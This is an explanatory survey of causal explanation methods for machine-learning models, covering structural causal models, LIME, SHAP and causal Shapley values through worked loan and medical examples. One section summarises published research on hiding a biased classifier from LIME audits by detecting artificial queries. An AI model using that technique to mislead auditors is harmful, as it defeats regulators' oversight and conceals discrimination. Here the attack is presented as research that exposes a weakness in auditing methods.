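# Causal explanation methods for machine-learning models: why few exist and how they could be evaluated

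## What makes an explanation of a model causal

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data by a training algorithm. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a doctor's note, and returns an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. A large model contains so many fitted numbers that nobody can tell from reading them why a bank refused a particular applicant. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model, and often one input, and return something a person can use, such as a score for each feature of the input. The explained model, written f, is the model whose behaviour someone wants to understand.

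A causal explanation of a model f describes how its output would change if someone altered a feature of the input, a property the input expresses, or a part of the model itself. The idea comes from the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is roughly a clean experiment that changes C and affects E, if at all, only through C.

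Explaining E then means showing how E would have differed if its causes had differed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with an old example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why he did not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

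The same entry counts a computation as a causal explanation by interventionist standards if it correctly describes how outputs change when someone intervenes on the inputs. Some philosophers disagree and place computational explanations closer to non-causal ones, such as those based on a mathematical theorem. The label matters little for testing an explanation of f, because anyone can alter the input, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

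Psychology gives another reason to want causal explanations. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask contrastive questions, such as why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. He also concluded that a statistical generalisation, such as "most people like you are refused", doesn't satisfy people even when it is true, unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself.

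### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Answering a what-if question takes a description of the system that still holds after someone has interfered with it. The standard tool is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model (the noise terms);
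- modelled variables V;
- one function for each modelled variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its noise;
- a probability distribution over U.

The variable on the left of each equation gets its value from the variables on the right, so the equation cannot be rearranged as in algebra.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks to the level of the flame if it is on the grill. With all three conditions met and the knob at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to 1 by other means, whatever the knob and the igniter are doing, we represent this by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and solving again. The meat now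 comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes pass only from causes to effects.

The do-operator denotes this replacement. The expression do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged.

Setting a variable is different from observing it. A barometer reading and a storm share a cause, atmospheric pressure. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather. In symbols, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the correlation depends on the link from pressure to needle, which the intervention breaks.

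### Associational, interventional and counterfactual questions

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels. Associational questions, written P(y | x), are about how variables occur together, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. Interventional questions, written P(y | do(x)), are about the effect of setting a variable, such as what sales will be if a shop doubles its price. Past sales figures cannot answer this, because earlier price rises happened under different market conditions. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his current salary and that he completed only two years. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been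 x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the last two levels by time, since interventional questions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past.

The three questions can have very different answers in the same population. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. A drug raises survival from 70 to 100 per cent in resistant patients and lowers it from 30 per cent to zero in everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in resistant people.

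Among patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet if everybody took it, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug is associated with survival because the people who get it are mostly the people it helps. The counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved patients who went untreated and died. It would have saved about 2 per cent of them, a figure that comes from the equations because no trial can go back and treat patients who have died.

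Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. More data of the same kind do not help. To move up a level, an investigator needs an experiment or an assumption about how the system works.

### A loan decision, worked through

A small invented case shows how a counterfactual calculation goes. A bank holds two facts about each applicant: years of training, X1, and income, X2, in some convenient unit. Training raises income:

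X2 = 2·X1 + U

X1 follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The noise U, which stands for everything else that affects income, is normal with mean 1 and variance 1 and is independent of X1. The bank's model uses income as the score, f(X1, X2) = X2, and an applicant needs a score of 10 to get a loan.

A bank refuses an applicant with three years of training and an income of 7. Calculating whether one more year of training would have changed the decision takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction.

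1. Infer the noise. The record shows X1 = 3 and X2 = 7, so 7 = 2·3 + U and U = 1.
2. Intervene. Set X1 = 4, whatever normally determines how long this person trains.
3. Recompute. With the same noise, X2 = 2·4 + 1 = 9. The score is 9, and the bank still refuses.

The first step makes the answer specific to this applicant by working out their noise term from the record. The interventional question is instead what would happen if everyone trained for four years. Incomes would then be normal with mean 9 and variance 1, and about 16 per cent of people would reach 10. That percentage does not apply to the applicant, whose noise term is already known. Another applicant with three years of training and an income of 8 has U = 2, so the extra year would have raised that person's income to exactly 10, enough to get the loan.

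### The model and the world

Suppose somebody asks whether training matters to the bank's decision. One way to find out is to change training to 4 in the applicant's record, leave income at 7, and run f again. The score stays at 7, as it would for any value of training, because f doesn't use that field. Yet the calculation above showed that another year of training would have raised the score from 7 to 9.

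Both answers are correct. Editing the record shows how the model turns inputs into outputs. The three-step calculation works out how the world produces the inputs, then runs the model on them. A regulator checking whether the bank penalises people for short training needs the first answer, while an applicant deciding whether to enrol on a course needs the second. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) also separates the two in its notation, using f for the predictive model and a different symbol for the causal model of the world.

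Most of the usual obstacles to causal inference do not arise for questions about f if f is no longer training, always returns the same output for the same input, and can be queried at little cost. An investigator can then change any input at will and observe the result. Because the investigator sets the inputs directly, there is no hidden common cause of input and output. Counterfactuals are also observable, because the same record can go through the model twice with one entry changed, which is impossible with a patient in medicine. Even a neural network, a model built from layers of simple computing units, fits the definition of a structural causal model. Karimi treats the layers and the output as the modelled variables, and the particular input, together with any randomness in the run, as the background variables. The conditions on f can fail, for example when a company updates its model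 without notice, charges for every query, or samples its outputs at random.

Questions about the world are much harder, because somebody has to supply the equation for income. The bank's records will not do it. They would look exactly the same if the truth were

X1 = 0.4·X2 + W

with income normal (mean 5, variance 5) and W an independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.2. In that world money pays for training and training does nothing for income. The averages, the spreads and the correlation all match the original. But the further year now leaves the applicant's income at 7 instead of raising it to 9. With noise of a different shape the data can sometimes give the direction away, and Pearl lists a method for linear models with non-normal noise among the tools of causal discovery. With normal noise nothing in the records separates the two stories. A real bank has dozens of features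 and has run no experiments on its customers' incomes, so a causal model of that world is usually missing.

Confusing a causal claim about a model with a causal claim about the world can do harm. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they survived more often than other pneumonia patients, and the model learned that pattern. "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" is a correct causal statement about the model, but a doctor who takes it as a statement about the disease could send home a patient who needs intensive care.

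Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the model's output. The explanation in the pneumonia case is faithful, and it is useful mainly because it shows that nobody should rely on the model in a hospital with different admission habits. An explanation can also be convincing but unfaithful. Across the bank's applicants, training and score have a correlation of 0.89, so a method that only measured association would rate training as important. Many people would accept that explanation because they expect lenders to consider education, but editing the training field shows that it is wrong about f. An explanation may also be partly faithful, if it names some of the features that matter and misses others, or if it holds only for inputs close to the applicant's.

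The word "counterfactual" should be used carefully for the same reason. In research on explanation, it often means only an altered input that receives a different output. For the refused applicant, that could be the record with training 3 and income 10, and the explanation would be "Had your income been 10, you would have received the loan." This is a valid counterfactual about f, and the noise-inferring step is trivial because the score has no noise. But it doesn't describe how the applicant might have come to earn 10, or what else would have changed in the process. Pearl's counterfactuals about the applicant require the equation for income, whereas finding the altered record requires only access to f.

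### Features, concepts and activations

How much knowledge of the world an explanation needs also depends on what the investigator alters. Features are the easiest to alter, because a field in a record can be edited exactly. But the edited record may describe a person who could not exist. If a medical model takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs, changing one field at a time produces records of pregnant men. The output for such a record is a fact about f, but it may reflect only how f extrapolates to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

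Many questions concern concepts, which are properties that people can name but that no single feature of the input captures. An example is the patient's gender in a doctor's note. To change it, someone has to write a different note, in which the pronouns must change, and decide whether to also change details such as the patient's occupation or the way she describes her pain. An intervention on gender should change these details if they are effects of gender, but not if they are only correlated with it. So even an experiment that seems to concern only the model depends on causal assumptions about the world.

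Investigators can also exactly overwrite a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and let the rest of the computation run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go through the three kinds of question for a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a simple classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then that layer contains information about refusal. This is an association, and the rest of the network may not use the information. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal on the prompts tested, though perhaps not on others. The counterfactual question is which change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe associational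 evidence in interventional or counterfactual language.

They also regard counterfactual claims about activations as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for a single prompt and a fully specified edit, since a deterministic network can process the same prompt again with the edit in place. It is harder to determine what the edit means. The overwritten numbers might represent the harmfulness of the request or some property that tends to go with it, such as an aggressive tone, and the output could change in the same way in either case. Identifiability is the question of whether the available evidence supports a single interpretation or several equally well. Experiments on f are exact and take little compute, but they do not guarantee a single interpretation.

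## LIME: an experiment on the model summarised by a regression

Changing one field of a record and running f again shows exactly how that change affects the output. But a text classifier may respond to thousands of words in countless combinations, and nobody could read the results of testing them all. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs f on several thousand variations of one input and summarises the results in a short list of weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which was designed to work with any model that accepts queries. It is a feature attribution method, meaning it scores each input feature for its part in an output.

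### How LIME works

1. Describe the input x by parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A vector x′ of ones and zeros records which parts are present.
2. Perturb the input by switching off a random selection of its parts, many times over. Each selection z′ corresponds to an altered input z. For tables of numbers, the usual procedure is to add random noise to every field.
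3. Run f on every altered input and record the outputs.
4. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance from x.
5. Fit a simple surrogate model g to the weighted results, usually a linear one with few non-zero weights. Those weights are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate that minimises the sum of an error and a penalty:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

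L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

- G is the family of permitted surrogates, here linear models g(z′) = w·z′.
- π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) is the closeness weight, or kernel. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
- L is the squared gap between surrogate and model, summed over the samples with the closeness weights.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more.

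Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K features with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME found over 90 per cent of those words on average. A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged, whereas LIME removes several at once. The test did not check whether LIME correctly estimated how much each word mattered.

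The LIME paper also describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who looked at its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the patches that LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

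### Is LIME correlational?

Critics often call tools like LIME correlational. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's criticism that such explanations present correlations instead of information about the model's own computation.

LIME can be tested on the loan example, in which f returns income and does not use training. Adding independent noise to both fields of the refused applicant's record, (3, 7), produces records such as (5, 6) and (1, 9), for which f returns 6 and 9. Whatever the kernel, a linear surrogate with no penalty fits these outputs perfectly only with weights of 0 on training and 1 on income. The correlation of 0.89 between training and score among the bank's customers does not affect the explanation.

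A regression on the bank's ordinary records would also give 0 and 1, so that result alone doesn't show that the experiment was necessary. But suppose each record also lists income in a foreign currency, in a field that f ignores. The two income fields are perfectly correlated across the bank's customers, so no analysis of the existing records could reveal which one f uses. LIME adds independent noise to each field, which breaks the correlation, and the regression then puts the weight on the field that f uses. LIME's evidence about f is interventional because LIME sets the inputs itself, as the person who pushes the barometer needle does.

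LIME's weaknesses come from summarising the experiment with a regression. Suppose f returns the bank's decision instead of the score, 1 for an income of at least 10 and 0 otherwise. If the weighted samples follow a normal distribution around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, hardly any of them reach 10, and the regression gives income a weight of about 0.004. With a standard deviation of 3, the weight is about 0.08, some 18 times larger, even though the model and the applicant are the same. The applicant can't learn from either weight that the decision changes at 10.

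Independent noise also produces impossible records, like the pregnant men in the medical example. LIME may query f about a customer with nine years of training and an income of 2, although nine years normally go with an income of about 19. The choice of parts also limits the experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Switching patches of a photograph on and off cannot explain that label.

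The weight of 0 on training also describes only f, so it leaves out the rise in income that another year of training would bring.

LIME gathers its evidence by experiment, so it is wrong to call that evidence "correlational". That criticism does apply to reading its weights as effects in the world. As an account of f, LIME is flawed because it averages real effects over a neighbourhood that includes impossible inputs, and the user seldom has a reason to prefer one neighbourhood to another.

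### Hiding a biased model from LIME

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could exploit the artificial inputs. In their scenario the company wants to use a biased classifier f and has to let a regulator query it. It therefore deploys a wrapped version e:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here ψ is a harmless classifier that ignores race and gender. To recognise real records, Slack and colleagues added random noise to each record, as LIME does, and trained a random forest of 100 decision trees to tell the noisy copies from the originals.

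They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. For the defendants and the communities, ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race, and LIME ranked that feature first for every test record. For the loan applicants, ψ used the loan rate as a share of income, which LIME ranked first in 91 per cent of cases. In one defendant's explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0 and the weight on the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42. The wrapped classifier still made the same decision as the biased one on every real test record.

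Changing the kernel width did not prevent the attack, which worked equally well for widths from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features. The attack did need a detector that scored above roughly 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. SHAP, a tool that divides an output among the features by a rule from game theory, was harder to fool but still vulnerable. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend both tools.

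LIME's weights in these experiments correctly describe how e treats artificial records. The mistake is to assume that e treats real people the same way. A regulator who took real records and changed only race would probably have exposed the bias, because the detector would still have classified most of the edited records as real. That experiment is much smaller than LIME's, but it suits the regulator's question better.

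### Suppressor variables

A feature can be unrelated to the outcome and still improve a prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct for the baseline.

A small example follows the equations in Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Let y be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. Let x2 be the effect of age on blood pressure and x1 = y + x2 the blood pressure reading, both measured relative to the population average.

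| Patient | y | Age effect x2 | Blood pressure x1 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The age effect cannot predict the disease by itself, since each value occurs once among the ill and once among the healthy. Blood pressure alone is also misleading, because a rule that classifies anyone with a positive reading as ill gets B and C wrong. The model f = x1 − x2 gets all four right. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

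LIME applied to this f returns a weight of 1 for blood pressure and −1 for age, which makes them look equally important. The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In the more general case that Wilming and colleagues analysed, the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor has standard deviations s1 and s2 respectively and correlation c, and the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio w2/w1 = −c·s1/s2. With c = 0.8, s1 = 3 and s2 = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in absolute value as that of the only informative feature. LIME, SHAP and several other popular methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

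Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defined an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the outcome. Haufe and colleagues treat that dependence as a minimum requirement for any useful explanation, and LIME fails it. They argue that a doctor who sees age highlighted will conclude that the disease is related to age. Likewise, an auditor may see a large weight on gender and suspect discrimination when the model is subtracting gender's influence from another feature.

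However, f does use age. If someone changes patient A's age effect from 2 to 4 in the record and leaves the blood pressure at 3, the output moves from 1 to −1. Haufe and colleagues write of a nearly identical example that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. That is false of an edit to the record but true of an intervention in the world, where a patient with an age effect of 4 would also have a blood pressure of 5, so the output would stay at 1.

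A method that meets their requirement can still give a score to a feature the model ignores. Haufe and colleagues recommend a method called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It correctly gives suppressors a score of zero in their examples. In the loan example, however, it scores income at 5 and training at 2, although f ignores training. Removing age from f would leave it right about only two of the four patients, so highlighting a suppressor is not an error about the model. But the critics are right that the weight doesn't show why the model uses the feature, which is what the doctor and the auditor need to know.

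### A theorem about attribution methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution scores let a user work out how f responds when a feature changes. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over a baseline, a reference set of inputs such as the training data. A linear method, when f is a sum of separate functions of single features, scores each feature using only that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to x. The theorem does not apply to LIME because LIME isn't complete.

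The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around x, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of values the user is asking about. Second, the model must come from a family that can combine any local behaviour under consideration with a piecewise linear continuation elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose the user wants to tell models whose score rises with income near x from models whose score falls. Specificity is the rate at which a rule correctly recognises the first kind, and sensitivity the rate for the second, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. For any rule that uses only the attribution scores, the theorem gives

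specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with both rates at one half.

A model with a single feature shows why, because completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) minus the baseline average. If an applicant with an income of 7 has a score of 7 and the baseline average is 9, income gets an attribution of −2, even if a higher income would raise the score. Changing f only at incomes far from 7 can lower the average to 5 and so raise the attribution to +2, although the model behaves the same near this applicant's income. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such models for any pair of local behaviours.

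The worst case may be rare in practice, so the paper also reports experiments with ten neural networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of them. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

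Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about f by stating each question exactly and then querying the model about it. They calculate that, for a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1 per cent change in output from a 5 per cent change in a feature more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. LIME already makes thousands of queries, but it uses them to fit one general-purpose summary.

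### Causal structure inside LIME

One way to avoid impossible records is to generate samples consistent with the causal relationships in the data. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) introduces CALIME, a variant of LIME that does this. The paper describes a bank that rejects a 24-year-old applicant with a high-school education. LIME attributes the rejection to education level, partly because its samples include invented applicants such as a 24-year-old with a doctorate.

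CALIME first runs a causal discovery algorithm, which uses the data to infer a graph of which features cause which. CALIME then draws new values for the features that have no causes in the graph and uses regressions to predict the features that depend on them. The remaining steps are the same as in LIME. The discovery algorithm assumes no hidden common causes, no selection bias, no feedback, and noise that is added to each effect. It handles only continuous features.

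Cinquini and Guidotti tested CALIME with random forests and neural networks on five public datasets. They measured fidelity by R², the share of variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² rose from 0.489 with LIME to 0.683 with CALIME on red wine data, but only from 0.657 to 0.661 on banknote data. CALIME's samples were also closer to real records than LIME's. CALIME was more stable than LIME when explanations used more than four features, but it took about ten times as long.

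These figures are weak evidence of a better causal explanation. Each method's R² comes from its own samples, and a surrogate may fit better only because its samples are easier to fit. None of the measures compares the weights with a known causal effect. Cinquini and Guidotti prefer CALIME's higher weights on two banknote features, arguing that LIME depends on correlations in the data that may be spurious. But LIME perturbs the features independently, so its samples lack those correlations. The features are also all measurements of the same digital image, so it is hard to say what it would mean for one to cause another.

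More realistic samples can improve an account of f, but its weights still don't measure effects in the world. In the loan example, a sampler of this kind would draw a new value for training and predict income as 2·training + 1, which puts every sample on a straight line. Weights of 0 on training and 1 on income then fit perfectly, but so do weights of 2 and 0. Adding noise to the predicted incomes brings back 0 and 1, the weights LIME originally gave. The applicant still doesn't learn that another year of training would add 2 to the score, because a regression that includes income holds income fixed when it estimates the weight on training.

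### LIME variants in 2025 and 2026

Causal versions of LIME have remained marginal. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?* that more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. Their survey sorts 48 related methods by the problems they address: poor focus on the input in question, poor fit to the model, explanations that are hard to read, results that vary between runs, and slow computation. It has no category for causal structure and does not include CALIME. Some variants do address weaknesses described above. OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically, and GMM-LIME draws its samples from a statistical model of the data. But Knab and colleagues found no public code for half the methods, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to know which variants are improvements.

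One suggestion is to use large language models to generate LIME's samples for text. The samples would then be sentences that someone might write, rather than sentences with missing words. However, the changes to different words would be less independent, because a language model that rewrites one word tends to adjust others to match. This makes it harder to tell from the regression which change affected the output.

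Criticism of the whole approach has also grown. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should put less effort into explaining opaque models after the fact and more into verifying their outputs. They note that "explanation" in this field generally refers to "how a model works, not how the world works".

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. For example, a bank's records might contain two nearly identical measures of income. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first measure, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, so it would not be stable. Leaving the two measures unordered would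 avoid the change, but the ranking would then be incomplete. Averaging the scores over many retrained models would make the ranking more stable, but it would no longer describe the one model the bank uses.

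## Shapley values with and without a causal graph

LIME's weights belong to a surrogate model and need not add up to any particular value. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It takes the difference between f's output for one input and f's average output, and divides all of it among the features. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for the members of a team to share a payment.

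Shapley's rule lets the players join the team one at a time, notes how much each arrival changes the payoff, and averages over all possible orders of arrival. In SHAP the players are features, and the payoff v(S) is the output to expect from f when only the features in the set S are known. For n features in a set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

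The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two features the formula shrinks to

φ_1 = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, two players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and each player's share in a sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each game. Computing it exactly takes a lot of computation, since 30 features already form more than a billion sets. SHAP's general-purpose version therefore samples sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, much as LIME does.

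The model f can't run with an empty field the way a team can play without one of its members, so calculating v(S) requires choosing values for the fields outside S. That choice determines which features get any credit.

### Three ways to leave a feature out

- Marginal sampling fills the missing fields from randomly chosen records and ignores the known values: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditioning fills them from records that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
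- The causal version sets the known features by intervention and lets the effects spread through a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

In the loan example, the refused applicant has three years of training and an income of 7, against averages of 2 and 5. The model returns income as the score, so there are 7 − 5 = 2 points to share. If only income is known, all three versions give v = 7. If only training is known, marginal sampling draws incomes from all customers and expects a score of 5. The causal version expects 7, because setting training to 3 brings the average income to 2·3 + 1. The shares are then

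marginal: training ½·(5 − 5) + ½·(7 − 7) = 0, income ½·(7 − 5) + ½·(7 − 5) = 2

causal: training ½·(7 − 5) + ½·(7 − 7) = 1, income ½·(7 − 5) + ½·(7 − 7) = 1

Conditioning also gives 1 and 1, because customers with three years of training earn 7 on average. It agrees with the causal version here only because the known cause helps to predict its effect. The two differ if the bank uses training as the score instead. The applicant then scores 3 against an average of 2, so there is one point to share. Income has no effect on training, so setting income to 7 leaves the expected score at 2. But customers who earn 7 have trained for 2.8 years on average, so conditioning on income raises the expected score to 2.8. Conditioning therefore gives income ½·(2.8 − 2) + ½·(3 − 3) = 0.4.

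| Version | Score = income: training, income | Score = training: training, income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Causal | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Conditioning thus gives income 40 per cent of the credit for a score that doesn't depend on it. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never changes the payoff gets no credit, because the payoff here is v, and knowing someone's income changes the expected score. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this point with two binary features that are always equal and a model that uses only one of them.

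### Direct use or total influence

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations of the model's output. These are hard to estimate, so their software approximated them by sampling from marginal distributions, which they justified by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP values should have been defined with marginal distributions in the first place.

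Their argument separates a customer's real income from the number in the program's income field. Typing a different number there leaves every other field as it was, so an intervention on the fields in S doesn't disturb the distribution of the rest:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here Y is the program's output, and the right-hand side is marginal sampling. The only causal knowledge required is that a program's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution, because these would move it away from the correct answer.

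They also tested both methods on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its difference from the average. Marginal sampling came closer to this value than conditioning did, both on simulated data with 3 and 10 features and on smartphone sensor data. But this value counts only the model's direct use of a feature. The tests confirm that conditioning misreports direct use, but they can't show whether an explanation should also include indirect effects.

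Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, think it should. They introduced the causal version above, and their main example is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington from the date, season and weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explain the two predictions almost identically, by temperature. Causal values also credit the season, which affects the temperature, so they reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values ignore any root cause that acts only through other features, such as a genetic marker, whereas people give such causes considerable weight. They base this on psychological research into how people judge causes, and left user studies of the explanations to future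 work.

One camp asks about the model and the other about the world. The marginal values, 0 for training and 2 for income, show which fields the bank's program uses. The causal values, 1 for each, also include the effect of the applicant's training on the score through income. Heskes and colleagues split each causal value into a direct and an indirect part. In the loan example, training's 1 is all indirect and income's 1 is all direct.

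Even a causal Shapley value does not measure the size of a causal effect. Setting training to 3 raises the expected score from 5 to 7, an effect of 2, but training's causal Shapley value is only 1. In half of the orders, income is already fixed at 7 when training is set, so setting training does not change the expected score. An applicant who took the 1 as the benefit of a year's training would underestimate that benefit by half.

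### Explaining diabetes or explaining the prediction

Conditioning can also give credit with the wrong sign. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who measures blood glucose to test for diabetes in patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Glucose G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

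The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. A reading of 129 after an average breakfast (C = 60) is halfway between the 109 expected of a healthy patient and the 149 expected of a diabetic one, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15 per cent. With the same reading, the probability is over 99 per cent if the patient ate very little (C = 10) and practically zero if the patient ate a great deal (C = 110), because the large breakfast accounts for the reading. Shapley values based on conditioning therefore show carbohydrates lowering the risk of diabetes, although breakfast and diabetes are independent in this population.

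Statisticians call G a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes. Martin and Haufe avoid this by intervening on the other features while still observing the one whose importance they want to measure:

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Setting glucose by intervention removes its link to diabetes, so breakfast gives the doctor no information and gets a Shapley value of zero. Glucose keeps a positive value because a high reading is still evidence of diabetes.

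Breakfast is a suppressor variable here, like age in the blood pressure example. Zero is the right value for it as a sign of diabetes, but a good model still uses breakfast in its computation, so zero is wrong as a description of the model. In the formula, Y is the disease itself and the model f doesn't appear, so cc-Shapley values explain the disease rather than the model's output.

### Sharing credit along a causal chain

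People who agree on the graph can still disagree about how to share credit between a cause and its effect. One proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the loan example, training then comes first and gets both points, and income gets 0. For the other applicant, who has the same training and an income of 8, training gets 2 of the three points and income gets 1 for the part of this person's income that training doesn't explain. These numbers match the effects of the interventions.

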